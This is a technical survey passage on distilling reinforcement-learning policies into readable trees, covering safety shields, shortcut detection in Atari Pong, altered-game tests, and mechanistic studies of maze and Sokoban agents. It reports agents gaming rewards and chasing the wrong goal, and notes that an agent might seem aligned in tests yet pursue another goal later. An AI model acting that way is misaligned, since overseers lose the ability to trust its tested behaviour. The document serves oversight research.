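An engineer who wants to keep using the network could prove a limit on how far its actions differ from the copy's. Suppose the system from the stability example is safe while the deviation *x* is at most 0.9 in size. The copy's action, −0.2*x*, reduces any such deviation to at most 0.81. If the network's action is always within 0.09 of the copy's in this range, the next deviation is still at most 0.9, so the network is safe too. The limit must hold in every state, not just on average. When the only actions are "left" and "right", they can't differ by a small amount, so the two policies must agree wherever the wrong action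 would be unsafe.

Proving a limit on how far the network's output can differ from the tree's requires a network verifier, so the tree does not avoid the hard step of verifying the network. It may make that step easier by dividing the problem into regions. LinearizeNN, one of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe, does this for a network that controls a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Each region of positions and headings has a linear formula, and the verifier must prove that the network's output stays within a set margin of the formula's. A second network generates the camera images, so the proof applies to a real aircraft only if these images resemble what a real camera would record.

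Zhu and colleagues use a verified program as a shield, which overrides the network when necessary. They first search for a linear program that imitates the network, with a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. They then look for a polynomial *E*(*s*) that meets three conditions:

- *E* is above zero in every unsafe state.
- *E* is zero or below in every starting state.
- *E* never increases while the program acts.

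If they find one, the program can never reach an unsafe state, since *E* would have to rise to get there. If not, the algorithm shrinks the range of starting states and tries again. It then finds more programs for the starting states not yet covered and joins all the programs with if-then-else.

In use, the shield predicts the state that the network's next action will lead to. If *E* is still zero or below in that state, the shield uses the network's action. Otherwise, it uses the program's. In the example above, *E* could be *x*² − 0.81. Suppose the deviation *x* is 0.8 and the network chooses an action of 0.1. The next deviation would be 0.98, where *E* is above zero, so the shield uses the program's action of −0.16, and the deviation falls to 0.72.

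This guarantee does not depend on how closely the program imitates the network, though a poor imitation may interrupt the network more often. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The networks broke the safety rules in eight of the tasks without a shield and in none with one. The table shows five of the eight.

| Task | Inputs | Failures without shield | Interventions by shield | Extra running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
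|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 10% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 5% | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car convoy | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 694 | 1,135 |

The shielded networks settled faster than the programs alone, which is the reason to keep a network. On the oscillator, however, the network kept returning to the edge of the safe range, so the shield intervened in almost 2 per cent of all steps. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary.

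The search for *E* can also fail. It found nothing for the pendulum within two hours when using polynomials of degree 2, and it ran out of time on the eight-car convoy when using degree 8. The results above use degree 4.

The shield also needs accurate equations of motion, both for the proof and for predicting the next state. The method can allow for disturbances up to a set limit, but not for a system that differs from its model by more than that limit. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in cart-pole by 0.15 metres, they could keep the old network but needed a new program and a new proof for the new equations. Finding them took about four minutes.

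## Can a readable copy show that an agent learned the wrong thing?

A proof checks only the properties someone specified, but reading a policy can also reveal faults nobody suspected. One such fault is reliance on a shortcut, a cue that predicts reward in training but that the designer did not intend the agent to use. The agent earns a high return until the cue stops predicting reward. The best-documented case is in Atari Pong.

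### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, which process the screen in two readable stages before choosing an action. The first stage turns the screen into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. The second computes relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two paddles. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these quantities alone, and VIPER then copies the network into a tree. In the main experiments, the object lists came from the console's memory and were almost free of errors.

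These agents averaged 17.2 points on Pong, where the maximum is 21, and a conventional network that learned from screen images averaged 16.4. The scores showed no sign of a fault. But when the researchers followed the tree's path for one game state, they found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and hardly at all on the ball. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's was 0.996, so an agent can hit the ball by lining up with the opponent.

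Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that watches the ball and aims past the opponent. Such maps show where the important information is but not how the network uses it.

To test what they had read in the tree, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The tree agents and the image-based network both fell to the level of random play. The tree was not a copy of that network, so it could not explain the network's behavior, but it led the researchers to the experiment that provided the evidence.

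An invisible opponent also produces screens that the network never met in training, and a network can fail on unfamiliar images for many reasons. A second test avoids most of this problem. The opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit it. Every object looks normal, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the approaching ball is. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, a set of altered Atari games, report the scores for this "lazy" opponent:

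| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO network trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO network trained against the lazy opponent | – | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | – | −20.1 |

The second row shows that the altered game is not too hard for this kind of network. The first row shows that the network depended on the opponent's movements, but it still did better than random play, so it may also have made some use of the ball.

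### Correcting the agent or editing the copy

The researchers corrected the SCoBots agent by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agent averaged 17.5 on ordinary Pong and could also play against the invisible opponent. Agents trained with an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball did not rely on the opponent either.

INTERPRETER, the method in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, lets people correct a policy without retraining it. It first drops inputs that never change during play, which leaves 54 of 172 in *Seaquest*. It then adds the difference between every two remaining inputs, so that a single test can check how far the paddle is above the ball. *Seaquest* has 1,431 of these differences. INTERPRETER collects states in a DAgger loop, grows ten trees with a limited number of leaves, and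 keeps the best. Finally, it writes the tree as a Python program of nested if-else statements and merges redundant branches. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games.

The published Pong program has six conditions. Five use the ball's position, usually relative to the agent's paddle, and one tests the height of the opponent's paddle. That test applies only when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half of the screen. The researchers replaced the opponent's paddle height with the ball's height in that test. The edited program did as well as before on ordinary Pong, and its score no longer dropped against the lazy opponent.

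In *Seaquest*, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the agents earn points by shooting enemies and seldom bring the divers to the surface. The researchers added a rule at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when the first diver's horizontal coordinate is above zero. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5 per cent of cases, up from 18.6 per cent. In *Tennis*, the problem was the quality of the copy, not what the agent had learned. No single program matched the teacher, so the researchers distilled one program for each side of the net and wrote a rule to switch between them. The combination outperformed a single program with the same number of nodes.

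These edits leave the network unchanged, so they help only if the program replaces it. It is also unclear how often readers would notice what needs editing. In a survey on Pong, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's program above three other kinds of policy for explainability, interpretability and trust, but they did not have to find the shortcut.

### Two inputs that move together

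In the Pong edit, replacing the opponent's height with the ball's made no real difference to the score in ordinary play. The main difficulty is that a tree-growing algorithm has to choose between the two heights using that same play, which contains very little information about which one a policy uses.

Suppose a network follows the ball, moving up in 500 of 1,000 recorded states and down in the other 500. In ten of these states the ball flickers off the screen, and the network relies on where the ball was a moment earlier. A test of the ball's current height therefore predicts the network's action in 990 states. A test of the opponent's height predicts it in 996, because the opponent is nearly always level with the ball. If the errors fall evenly on both sides, the Gini impurity is 0.020 after the ball test and 0.008 after the opponent test. CART therefore splits on the opponent's height,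 and a reader sees a shortcut in the tree that the network does not use.

With slightly different numbers, the network follows the paddle but CART produces a tree that follows the ball. This error is more dangerous, because someone reading the tree would conclude that the network is sound. Action agreement would not reveal either mistake, since both trees match the network in at least 99 per cent of states. A DAgger loop does not help much, because the opponent still follows the ball when the tree is playing. The flicker in this example is real, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest it explains why their agents preferred the paddle.

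In Pong, the SCoBots tree relies on the distance between the paddles, while INTERPRETER's program relies mostly on the distance to the ball. Reading the two policies doesn't show whether their teachers learned different habits or the two methods selected different inputs from ones that are almost interchangeable.

A case in which the teacher's rule was known in advance is more conclusive. INTERPRETER copied a human expert's rule for fertilizing a simulated maize field, which applies amounts of 27, 35 and 54 on days 39, 45 and 80 after sowing. The resulting program gave exactly the same amounts, but it never tests the date by itself. Each of its conditions compares a nitrogen figure with another quantity, such as the days since planting, the weight of the grain or the plant's biomass. Many of these quantities change during the season, so they can stand in for the date. The paper presents the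 program as an interpretation of the expert's rule. An agricultural expert confirmed that the important inputs made sense, and agronomically they do, although the original rule needs only the date.

The power-grid tree described earlier, which relied on connections while its network relied on line loads, may be another example. A tree trained directly on reward, as in SYMPOL, avoids this doubt because the tree is the agent.

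A copied tree therefore gives a hypothesis about the network. To test it, a researcher has to change one of the linked inputs in the game, leave the other alone, and run the network, because running only the tree would not show how the network responds. If the score falls, the input matters to the network. A more direct test would place the ball high and the opponent's paddle low, and record which way the network moves. Researchers could also label such states with the network's actions and add them to the tree's training data, so that CART can use the data to choose between the two inputs.

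### Tests on altered games

Games are convenient for such tests because a researcher can change one thing at a time. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. Researchers have to choose these values carefully. In Pong, for example, two memory cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites one of them at every step, so only changing the other moves the paddle.

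In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used HackAtari to test networks from six training algorithms on 17 games. Most of the changes they chose should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. The table gives typical scores for three of the algorithms before and after some of the changes. The IMPALA agents use a more complex network than the DQN agents.

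| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Boxing*, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Breakout*, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Freeway*, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| *Kangaroo*, monkeys and coconuts disabled | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The Pong result held for five of the six algorithms. The IMPALA networks were weaker players to begin with but lost little against the lazy opponent, so a network trained on Pong does not necessarily have the shortcut.

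More than 120 people also played 15 of the games. Their scores rose on 13, fell slightly on *Bank Heist* and fell clearly on *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the change was a new maze. Everyone played the original game first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but it probably doesn't explain the whole contrast with the networks, many of which lost nearly all their points.

A fall in score does not always mean that an agent relied on a misleading cue. In *Kangaroo*, the player's goal is to climb to the top floor and rescue a joey, but punching monkeys also earns points. An agent that scores by punching monkeys loses that source of points when they are removed. In the HackAtari experiments of Delfosse and colleagues, even PPO networks trained on the version without dangers scored 0. So these agents had not learned to reach the joey, which is a different fault from following the wrong object.

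Blüml and colleagues also tested SCoBots trees. Their performance fell the least overall, by about 20 per cent, and fell by less than 30 per cent on nine of the 15 games. But most changes to gameplay, as opposed to colours, still caused large drops in the performance of agents that work from lists of objects.

### What the rules can leave out

A tree cannot show a cue that is missing from its inputs, such as the colour that the image-based *Boxing* networks depended on. Object lists may also lack the oxygen level in *Seaquest* and the maze walls in *Ms. Pac-Man*, according to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. The SCoBots remedy for Pong deliberately removes the opponent from the inputs. This prevents the agent from using the shortcut, but a tree with those inputs could not reveal the shortcut in another network.

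Behaviour in rare states is also easy to miss. INTERPRETER records 10,000 steps for each of its ten trees, or 100,000 in total, so a situation that arises once in 10,000 steps appears about ten times. A tree with 32 leaves is unlikely to have a leaf for it. VIPER's weights can help if the teacher's Q-values mark the situation as critical, but not if they wrongly mark it as harmless.

Some situations that would reveal what an agent learned never occur in training. In the game *CoinRun*, an agent should collect a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ran to the end of the level without it. A tree copied from such an agent in the original levels could test the distance to either the coin or the end of the level and match the agent equally well.

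A wrong aim may not be visible in any single rule. In *Kangaroo*, "punch when a monkey is close" is a sensible rule, and so is stepping away from a falling coconut, but together the rules keep the agent on the bottom floor. The INTERPRETER paper reports that the joey and the divers were not among the inputs that mattered most to its *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest* programs. This is a useful warning sign, but an input can also be unimportant for harmless reasons. The researchers confirmed their suspicion by watching the agents play.

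In *Kangaroo*, the agent was doing what its reward encouraged, because punching monkeys earned more points than climbing. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, their agents completed the level. Such a correction can create a new fault, as it did in *Skiing*. They rewarded the agent according to its distance from the next two flags, so that it would ski between them, but it learned to stop there. It continued down the slope only after they added a reward for speed.

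## Does a faithful copy explain how the network works inside?

Distillation uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so a copy may respond to the same cues as the network and choose the same action in every state without showing how the network gets from input to action. A mechanistic explanation describes that internal computation, and researchers test it by changing the network's internal parts.

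### From the same actions to different computations

The argument for this limit runs as follows:

1. A researcher fits the surrogate to a set of states and the teacher's outputs in those states.
2. If two networks give the same outputs in those states, the fitting procedure returns the same surrogate for both.
3. Two networks can give the same outputs and compute them in different ways.
4. The surrogate therefore cannot show which computation produced the outputs.

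The argument still applies to VIPER, because the Q-values it uses are also outputs. DAgger queries the teacher on more states, but it too records only outputs. If the fitting procedure makes random choices, two fits may differ, but those differences don't reveal anything about the networks.

A very small example shows that the same outputs can come from different computations. Take two networks with one input *x* and two ReLU neurons each:

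output = max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*)

output = 1 + max(0, *x* − 1) − max(0, 1 − *x*)

Both networks return *x* for every input, so we can't tell them apart by testing their outputs. But if we force the first neuron of each network to zero when *x* is 2, the first network returns 0 and the second returns 1.

The difference matters more when the networks also act differently in new situations. Suppose one agent has memorized the way through each of 100 training mazes, while another searches for a route every time. Both take the shortest path from every square in those mazes. Fitting a tree to either agent therefore produces the same tree, which probably tests a few walls to identify the maze and then checks the agent's position. Someone reading the tree would conclude that the agent had memorized its routes, which would be wrong for the searching agent. In a new maze, the searching agent reaches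 the goal, but the memorizing agent has no route to follow.

Running the agents in new mazes would expose this difference, and so would fitting trees to the new data. But two agents could both search, one forward from its own position and the other backward from the goal. If both find shortest paths and break ties in the same way, they act alike in every maze. More testing can reduce doubt about how a network acts in untried states, but it cannot establish how the network computes its actions.

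### Redirecting a network in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the internals of a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

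The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. They fitted a simple statistical model to three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The model predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. Straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after they allowed for the number of steps along the path, so the agent seems to respond to how near the cheese looks. A distilled tree could have revealed the same pattern, given suitable inputs and mazes.

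Then they examined the network's activations, the numbers that its neurons pass on. Halfway through the network, these numbers form 128 grids, or channels, each with 16 by 16 entries. In 11 channels, the high values moved with the cheese when the researchers moved it. To check whether the network used these channels, they ran it on a second maze and copied the 11 channels from that run into a run on the original maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the action mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, though they also carry something else.

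The researchers could redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to 5.5. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation. The edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions on the direct path to the target square. The score averaged 0.647 over the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. Moving the real cheese steered the agent even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

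A tree fitted to this agent could not have shown that the network stores the cheese's position in several channels, or that changing one number is enough to redirect the agent. If the tree were fitted only to training mazes, it could not even have shown whether the agent was heading for the cheese or the corner, and the same problem arises with the coin in *CoinRun*.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

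In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC to play the game. The network carries a memory from step to step and runs through its three layers three times before each action. The researchers gave it no model of how the game responds to moves, yet it solved more levels when they made it wait at the start, as if it were using the time to plan.

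Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a mechanism other than planning could produce the same behaviour, so they looked for plans in the activations. They used probes, simple linear classifiers that predict a chosen fact from a network's internal state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or that the agent never would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe took as input the activations for a single square and had only 160 parameters, but predicted far better than similar probes given the board itself.

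When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The predictions became more accurate while the agent had to wait for five steps.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They used the probes' weights to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to set the desired direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random probes.

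| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better than random edits, which is good evidence that the plans guide the agent. But random edits still produced the "planned" result in about 30 per cent of cases in most settings, with wide variation between probes, so the evidence should be read with some caution.

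In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on harder, standard levels. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. The agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these loops seem to give the network time to compute. Its plans improved faster during loops than at comparable moments, and forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with a wait of the same length, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

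An ordinary distilled tree, whose only input is the current board, could not copy this habit. It always takes the same action on the same board, and Sokoban has no randomness, so once it returned to an earlier position it would repeat the same loop forever. In the training data, the teacher's loops would appear as identical boards with conflicting labels, and CART would count one of the labels as an error. Adding earlier boards or a step counter to the tree's inputs might let it reproduce the loops, but the tree still would not show that the teacher was forming a plan during them.

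### Reading the plan from the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plans without probes. Of the 96 channels in the network's three layers, 59 hold parts of a path. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means a box on that square will later move right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

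The weights between the channels show how the network builds a path. Some weights copy a high value to the next square in the same direction, and weaker ones let the path turn. This extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

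The researchers tested predictions from this account. They edited the channels in 10,000 recorded situations to make the agent take a different action. The edits succeeded in 88.1 per cent of cases for the movement channels and 99.7 per cent for a group of channels that pass on the next action. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and long paths faded on larger ones. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 stabilized longer paths and let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level.

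The account also explains that the agent prefers short routes because the shorter path usually connects the box to the target first. The path values do not fall with length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. A tree might show that the agent takes the shorter path, and a reader would naturally assume that it compares their lengths.

### A network rewritten exactly as a tree

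A tree can also be built directly from the network, without imitation. A ReLU network is a linear formula wherever the set of active neurons stays the same, so a tree can test whether each neuron is active and put the matching formula in each leaf. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a procedure for building one when the network has a single output. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) makes the same claim of equivalence for any activation function.

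Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, convert controllers that choose from a short list of actions. Their smallest example has two inputs, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and one hidden neuron, which outputs max(0, *x*₁). The network scores its three actions as 0.001, 0 and max(0, *x*₁), and takes the action with the highest score. The tree first tests whether the neuron is active, which happens when *x*₁ is above zero. If it is inactive, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the tree takes the first action. If it is active, the tree tests whether *x*₁ is above 0.001, and takes the third action if so and the first if not. For larger networks, the procedure uses linear programs to check which combinations of active neurons can occur, and creates branches only for those.

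The argument above does not apply to such a tree, because the procedure reads the network's weights instead of fitting its outputs. Converting the two networks from the earlier example, which both return *x*, would give two different trees. One would split at 0 and the other at 1, although each would have the formula *x* in both leaves. The split is unnecessary for computing *x*, but it contains information about the inside of the network. Pruning it to make the tree more readable would remove that information.

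An exact tree also solves the problem that proofs about a distilled copy may not hold for the original network. Chang and colleagues use their trees to verify the network and leave the network in control. Verification became up to 21 times faster for mountain car and up to twice as fast for cart-pole.

As explanations, however, these trees quickly become too large. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, describe a related type of network in which *M* neurons can represent an oblique tree with 2^*M* leaves, so 30 neurons could represent more than a billion. Chang and colleagues prove a better limit for their trees. With a fixed number of layers, inputs and actions, the number of nodes grows no faster than a power of the network's width. But for a cart-pole network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, the main term in their limit is

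(64⁴ / 4!)² · 2² ≈ 2 trillion.

The actual tree may be far smaller, because this is a worst case and leaves out a constant factor. The largest cart-pole network in the verification tests had two hidden layers of eight neurons.

Besides being large, an exact tree can obscure a mechanism that the network reuses. In the Sokoban network, one small set of weights extends paths on every square of the board. An exact tree would have to repeat the effects of those weights in a vast number of branches, and a reader would find it very hard to recognize them as one mechanism.

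Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, acknowledge that exact trees may be too complex to understand. Their method, RENTT, therefore uses the tree to calculate how much each input contributes to the output. They call the result a "ground truth" explanation, and report that common methods for estimating importance gave different answers, even when the correct answer was known. But they also note that researchers disagree about what "importance" means. A list of important inputs also leaves out the steps between input and output, so it would not reveal a plan that the network builds from both ends.

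### Copies built from concepts and modules

A copy can also use concepts, meaning properties that people have names for, such as "an enemy is close". *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) is about this kind of copying. What such a copy shows about the network depends on where the concept values come from. If a person or a separate program computes them from the game state, the copy is easier to read, but it is still evidence only about the network's behaviour.

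If a probe reads the concepts from the network's activations, the copy contains information from inside the network. This shows that the network has the concepts available, but not that it uses them. In the 2024 Sokoban study, a probe for the next box the agent would move scored 74.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Yet editing the activations along that probe changed the action as intended in only 5.5 per cent of cases on average. A tree that used "next box" as an input might match the agent well but mislead readers about what drives it, and only the edits would reveal the problem.

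Another approach is to train the network to be easier to take apart. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a pipeline that encourages a reinforcement learning network to form modules, then finds them and works out what they do. Suppose a driving network has one module that estimates the distance to the car ahead and another that decides when to brake. A researcher could fit a small tree to each module and test the explanation by changing the distance signal that passes between them. Each tree could still match its module's output without showing how the module computes it, because many computations could produce the same signal. But the unexplained computation would be divided into smaller parts. This approach would not help someone explain an ordinary network already in use, because the explanation would hold only for a network with this modular structure.

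### When behaviour is enough

A faithful copy can answer many of an overseer's questions without explaining the network's mechanism. An overseer who has to approve a driving agent, for example, mainly needs to know when it will brake. If two networks act alike in every state they could encounter, the difference between their computations has no effect on the road. That difference begins to matter when someone edits the network, trains it further or uses it outside the tested conditions. In the maze and Sokoban studies, researchers also noticed the agents' behaviour before they knew what to look for inside. They saw that the maze agent sometimes ran to the corner and that the Sokoban agent benefited from waiting.

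Mini and colleagues reply that behaviour can mislead, because an agent may appear to share its designer's goal in every test and pursue a different one later. Researchers who understood the mechanism could in principle detect the different goal beforehand. The Sokoban work offers some support, since the researchers used the mechanism to work out how to make the agent choose the longer path, but this was a harmless quirk in a small puzzle. The maze study doesn't show that looking inside would have revealed the agent's mistaken goal, because the researchers already knew about it when they began.

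Mechanistic accounts have fidelity problems too. Mini and colleagues picked out the cheese channels by eye and tuned the value of 5.5 on a single maze. When they subtracted the change in activations that the cheese causes, the agent became less likely to go to the cheese, as expected. But adding the change had no effect, which a simple account of the channels does not predict. In the Sokoban network, 21 of the 96 channels still have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the earlier probes gave weight to channels that merely vary with the plan. A probe can thus rely on misleading correlations inside a network, much as a tree can rely on misleading correlations among its inputs.

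Researchers have also disagreed about the algorithm. Bush and colleagues thought it strongly resembled a search that extends several plans at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare alternative plans by their value, because a probe for such values had failed. Their 2025 paper describes a search from both ends and compares the path activations to Q-values. The 2025 account is based on the weights and held up in four other trained networks, so it deserves more trust. But these networks are small, and their channels line up with the squares of a board, which makes a plan unusually easy to see. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

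If the tree itself controls the machine, it is no longer important whether the tree explains how the teacher network works inside. The tests on the path to a leaf are then the computation that produces the action, apart from any software that prepares the inputs. Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Monke and colleagues cite her on the dangers of opaque models in healthcare, finance and law, where a wrong decision can have serious consequences.

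For reinforcement learning, her advice means that an engineer whose readable policy performs well enough should run that policy instead of using it only to explain the network. Some readable policies don't meet that condition. The distilled tree for the two-legged walker performed far worse than its teacher, and a tree whose only input is the current board cannot take extra time to plan before moving in Sokoban. The engineer then has to accept the worse performance, look for a better readable policy, or keep the network and study its internals.

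## Where have distilled policies been put to use?

Engineers have tried distilled policies both as replacements for a neural network and as explanations that run alongside it. The trials that came closest to deployment used a test bed, where real equipment carries artificial traffic. The others used simulation or recorded data. None of the reports describes a distilled policy in service with real users.

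### Metis: video streaming and data-centre traffic

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Metis, a tool that turns neural networks trained for communication tasks into decision trees. One of these networks, Pensieve, runs in a video player that downloads video in four-second pieces. It chooses one of six quality levels for each piece, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. If it chooses too high a level, the video stalls. Another system, AuTO, schedules data transfers in a data centre. One of its networks sets the priority, speed and route of each long transfer, and another manages the queues for short ones.

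Metis uses a version of VIPER, then removes branches that add little accuracy. The Pensieve tree could have about 1,000 leaves before this pruning and had 200 afterwards. Each AuTO tree had 2,000 leaves.

The researchers tested the Pensieve tree on recordings of real mobile and broadband connections, and the AuTO trees on a test bed with 16 servers. The Pensieve tree's average viewing-quality score was within 0.6 per cent of its network's, and the AuTO trees performed within 2 per cent of their networks. The Pensieve tree chose the same quality level as the network only 84.3 per cent of the time, so most of its different choices must have done little harm to viewing quality.

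The savings were much larger than the losses. At a typical connection speed, downloading the Pensieve network added 9.36 seconds to a web page's load time, while downloading the tree added 0.06 seconds. The tree also used about a quarter as much extra memory. AuTO's network took 62 milliseconds per decision, and by then many short transfers had finished. The tree was 27 times faster, so it could also schedule medium-sized transfers individually. This shortened the average transfer time by 1.5 per cent on one workload and 4.4 per cent on another, even though the tree had not been trained on medium-sized transfers.

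Reading the tree also gave the researchers an idea for improving Pensieve. The tree's top two levels tested only the quality of the previous piece, which earlier hand-written methods had not used in this way. The researchers therefore connected this input directly to the network's output layer and retrained the network. Its score on test recordings rose by 5.1 per cent on average. This suggests that the tree had helped them find a useful input, although connecting a different input in the same way would have been a good check.

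The researchers also corrected a fault that the tree had copied from Pensieve, which almost never chose two of the middle quality levels. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice was always 2,850, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4 per cent of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. The researchers added more examples of the two rarely chosen levels to the tree's training data, and the new tree scored about 1 per cent higher than the network on average. The tree was not needed to find the fault, which others had already reported and which can be seen by counting the network's choices. Its advantage was that refitting it took less than a minute, whereas training Pensieve takes at least four hours.

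Hand-written rules are also readable, and they can outperform a distilled policy. On a steady connection of 1,300 kilobits per second, a simple rule based on how much video the player had buffered scored 1.050, compared with 0.986 for the tree and 0.983 for Pensieve. This was only one connection, and Pensieve generally does better than such rules.

### Trees on network cards and switches

Meng and colleagues also put the AuTO tree for long transfers on a programmable network card, where a decision took 9.37 microseconds on average. Congestion control, in which each sender must slow down before network queues overflow, needs even faster decisions. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022) set a limit of about 2 microseconds in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*.

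Their original teacher, a network with a memory, took 450 microseconds on the card even after they had simplified it. A smaller network without a memory took 17 microseconds. The card's processor cannot do decimal arithmetic in hardware and has only hundreds of bytes of memory for this purpose. A single tree small enough to fit did not perform well, so they used gradient boosting to copy the smaller network into up to ten trees, each at most four levels deep, and added up their outputs. These trees took 0.9 microseconds, which is about 19 times faster than the network they were copied from. The paper's headline speed-up of 500 times is relative to the network with a memory.

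In a simulator that gave both policies the same delay, the trees performed almost the same as their teacher. On a test bed with seven real network cards, the difference in speed affected performance. The table shows the rate of useful data as a share of the link's capacity and the average number of packets lost per transfer.

| Simultaneous transfers | Useful data, network | Useful data, trees | Packets lost, network | Packets lost, trees |
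|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 60,000 | 1.6 |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 16,000 | 7.0 |

The network did slightly better than the trees when there were few transfers, but with more transfers it reacted too late and left most of the link's capacity unused. The two policies behaved alike when their delays were equal, which is strong evidence that speed caused the trees' advantage.

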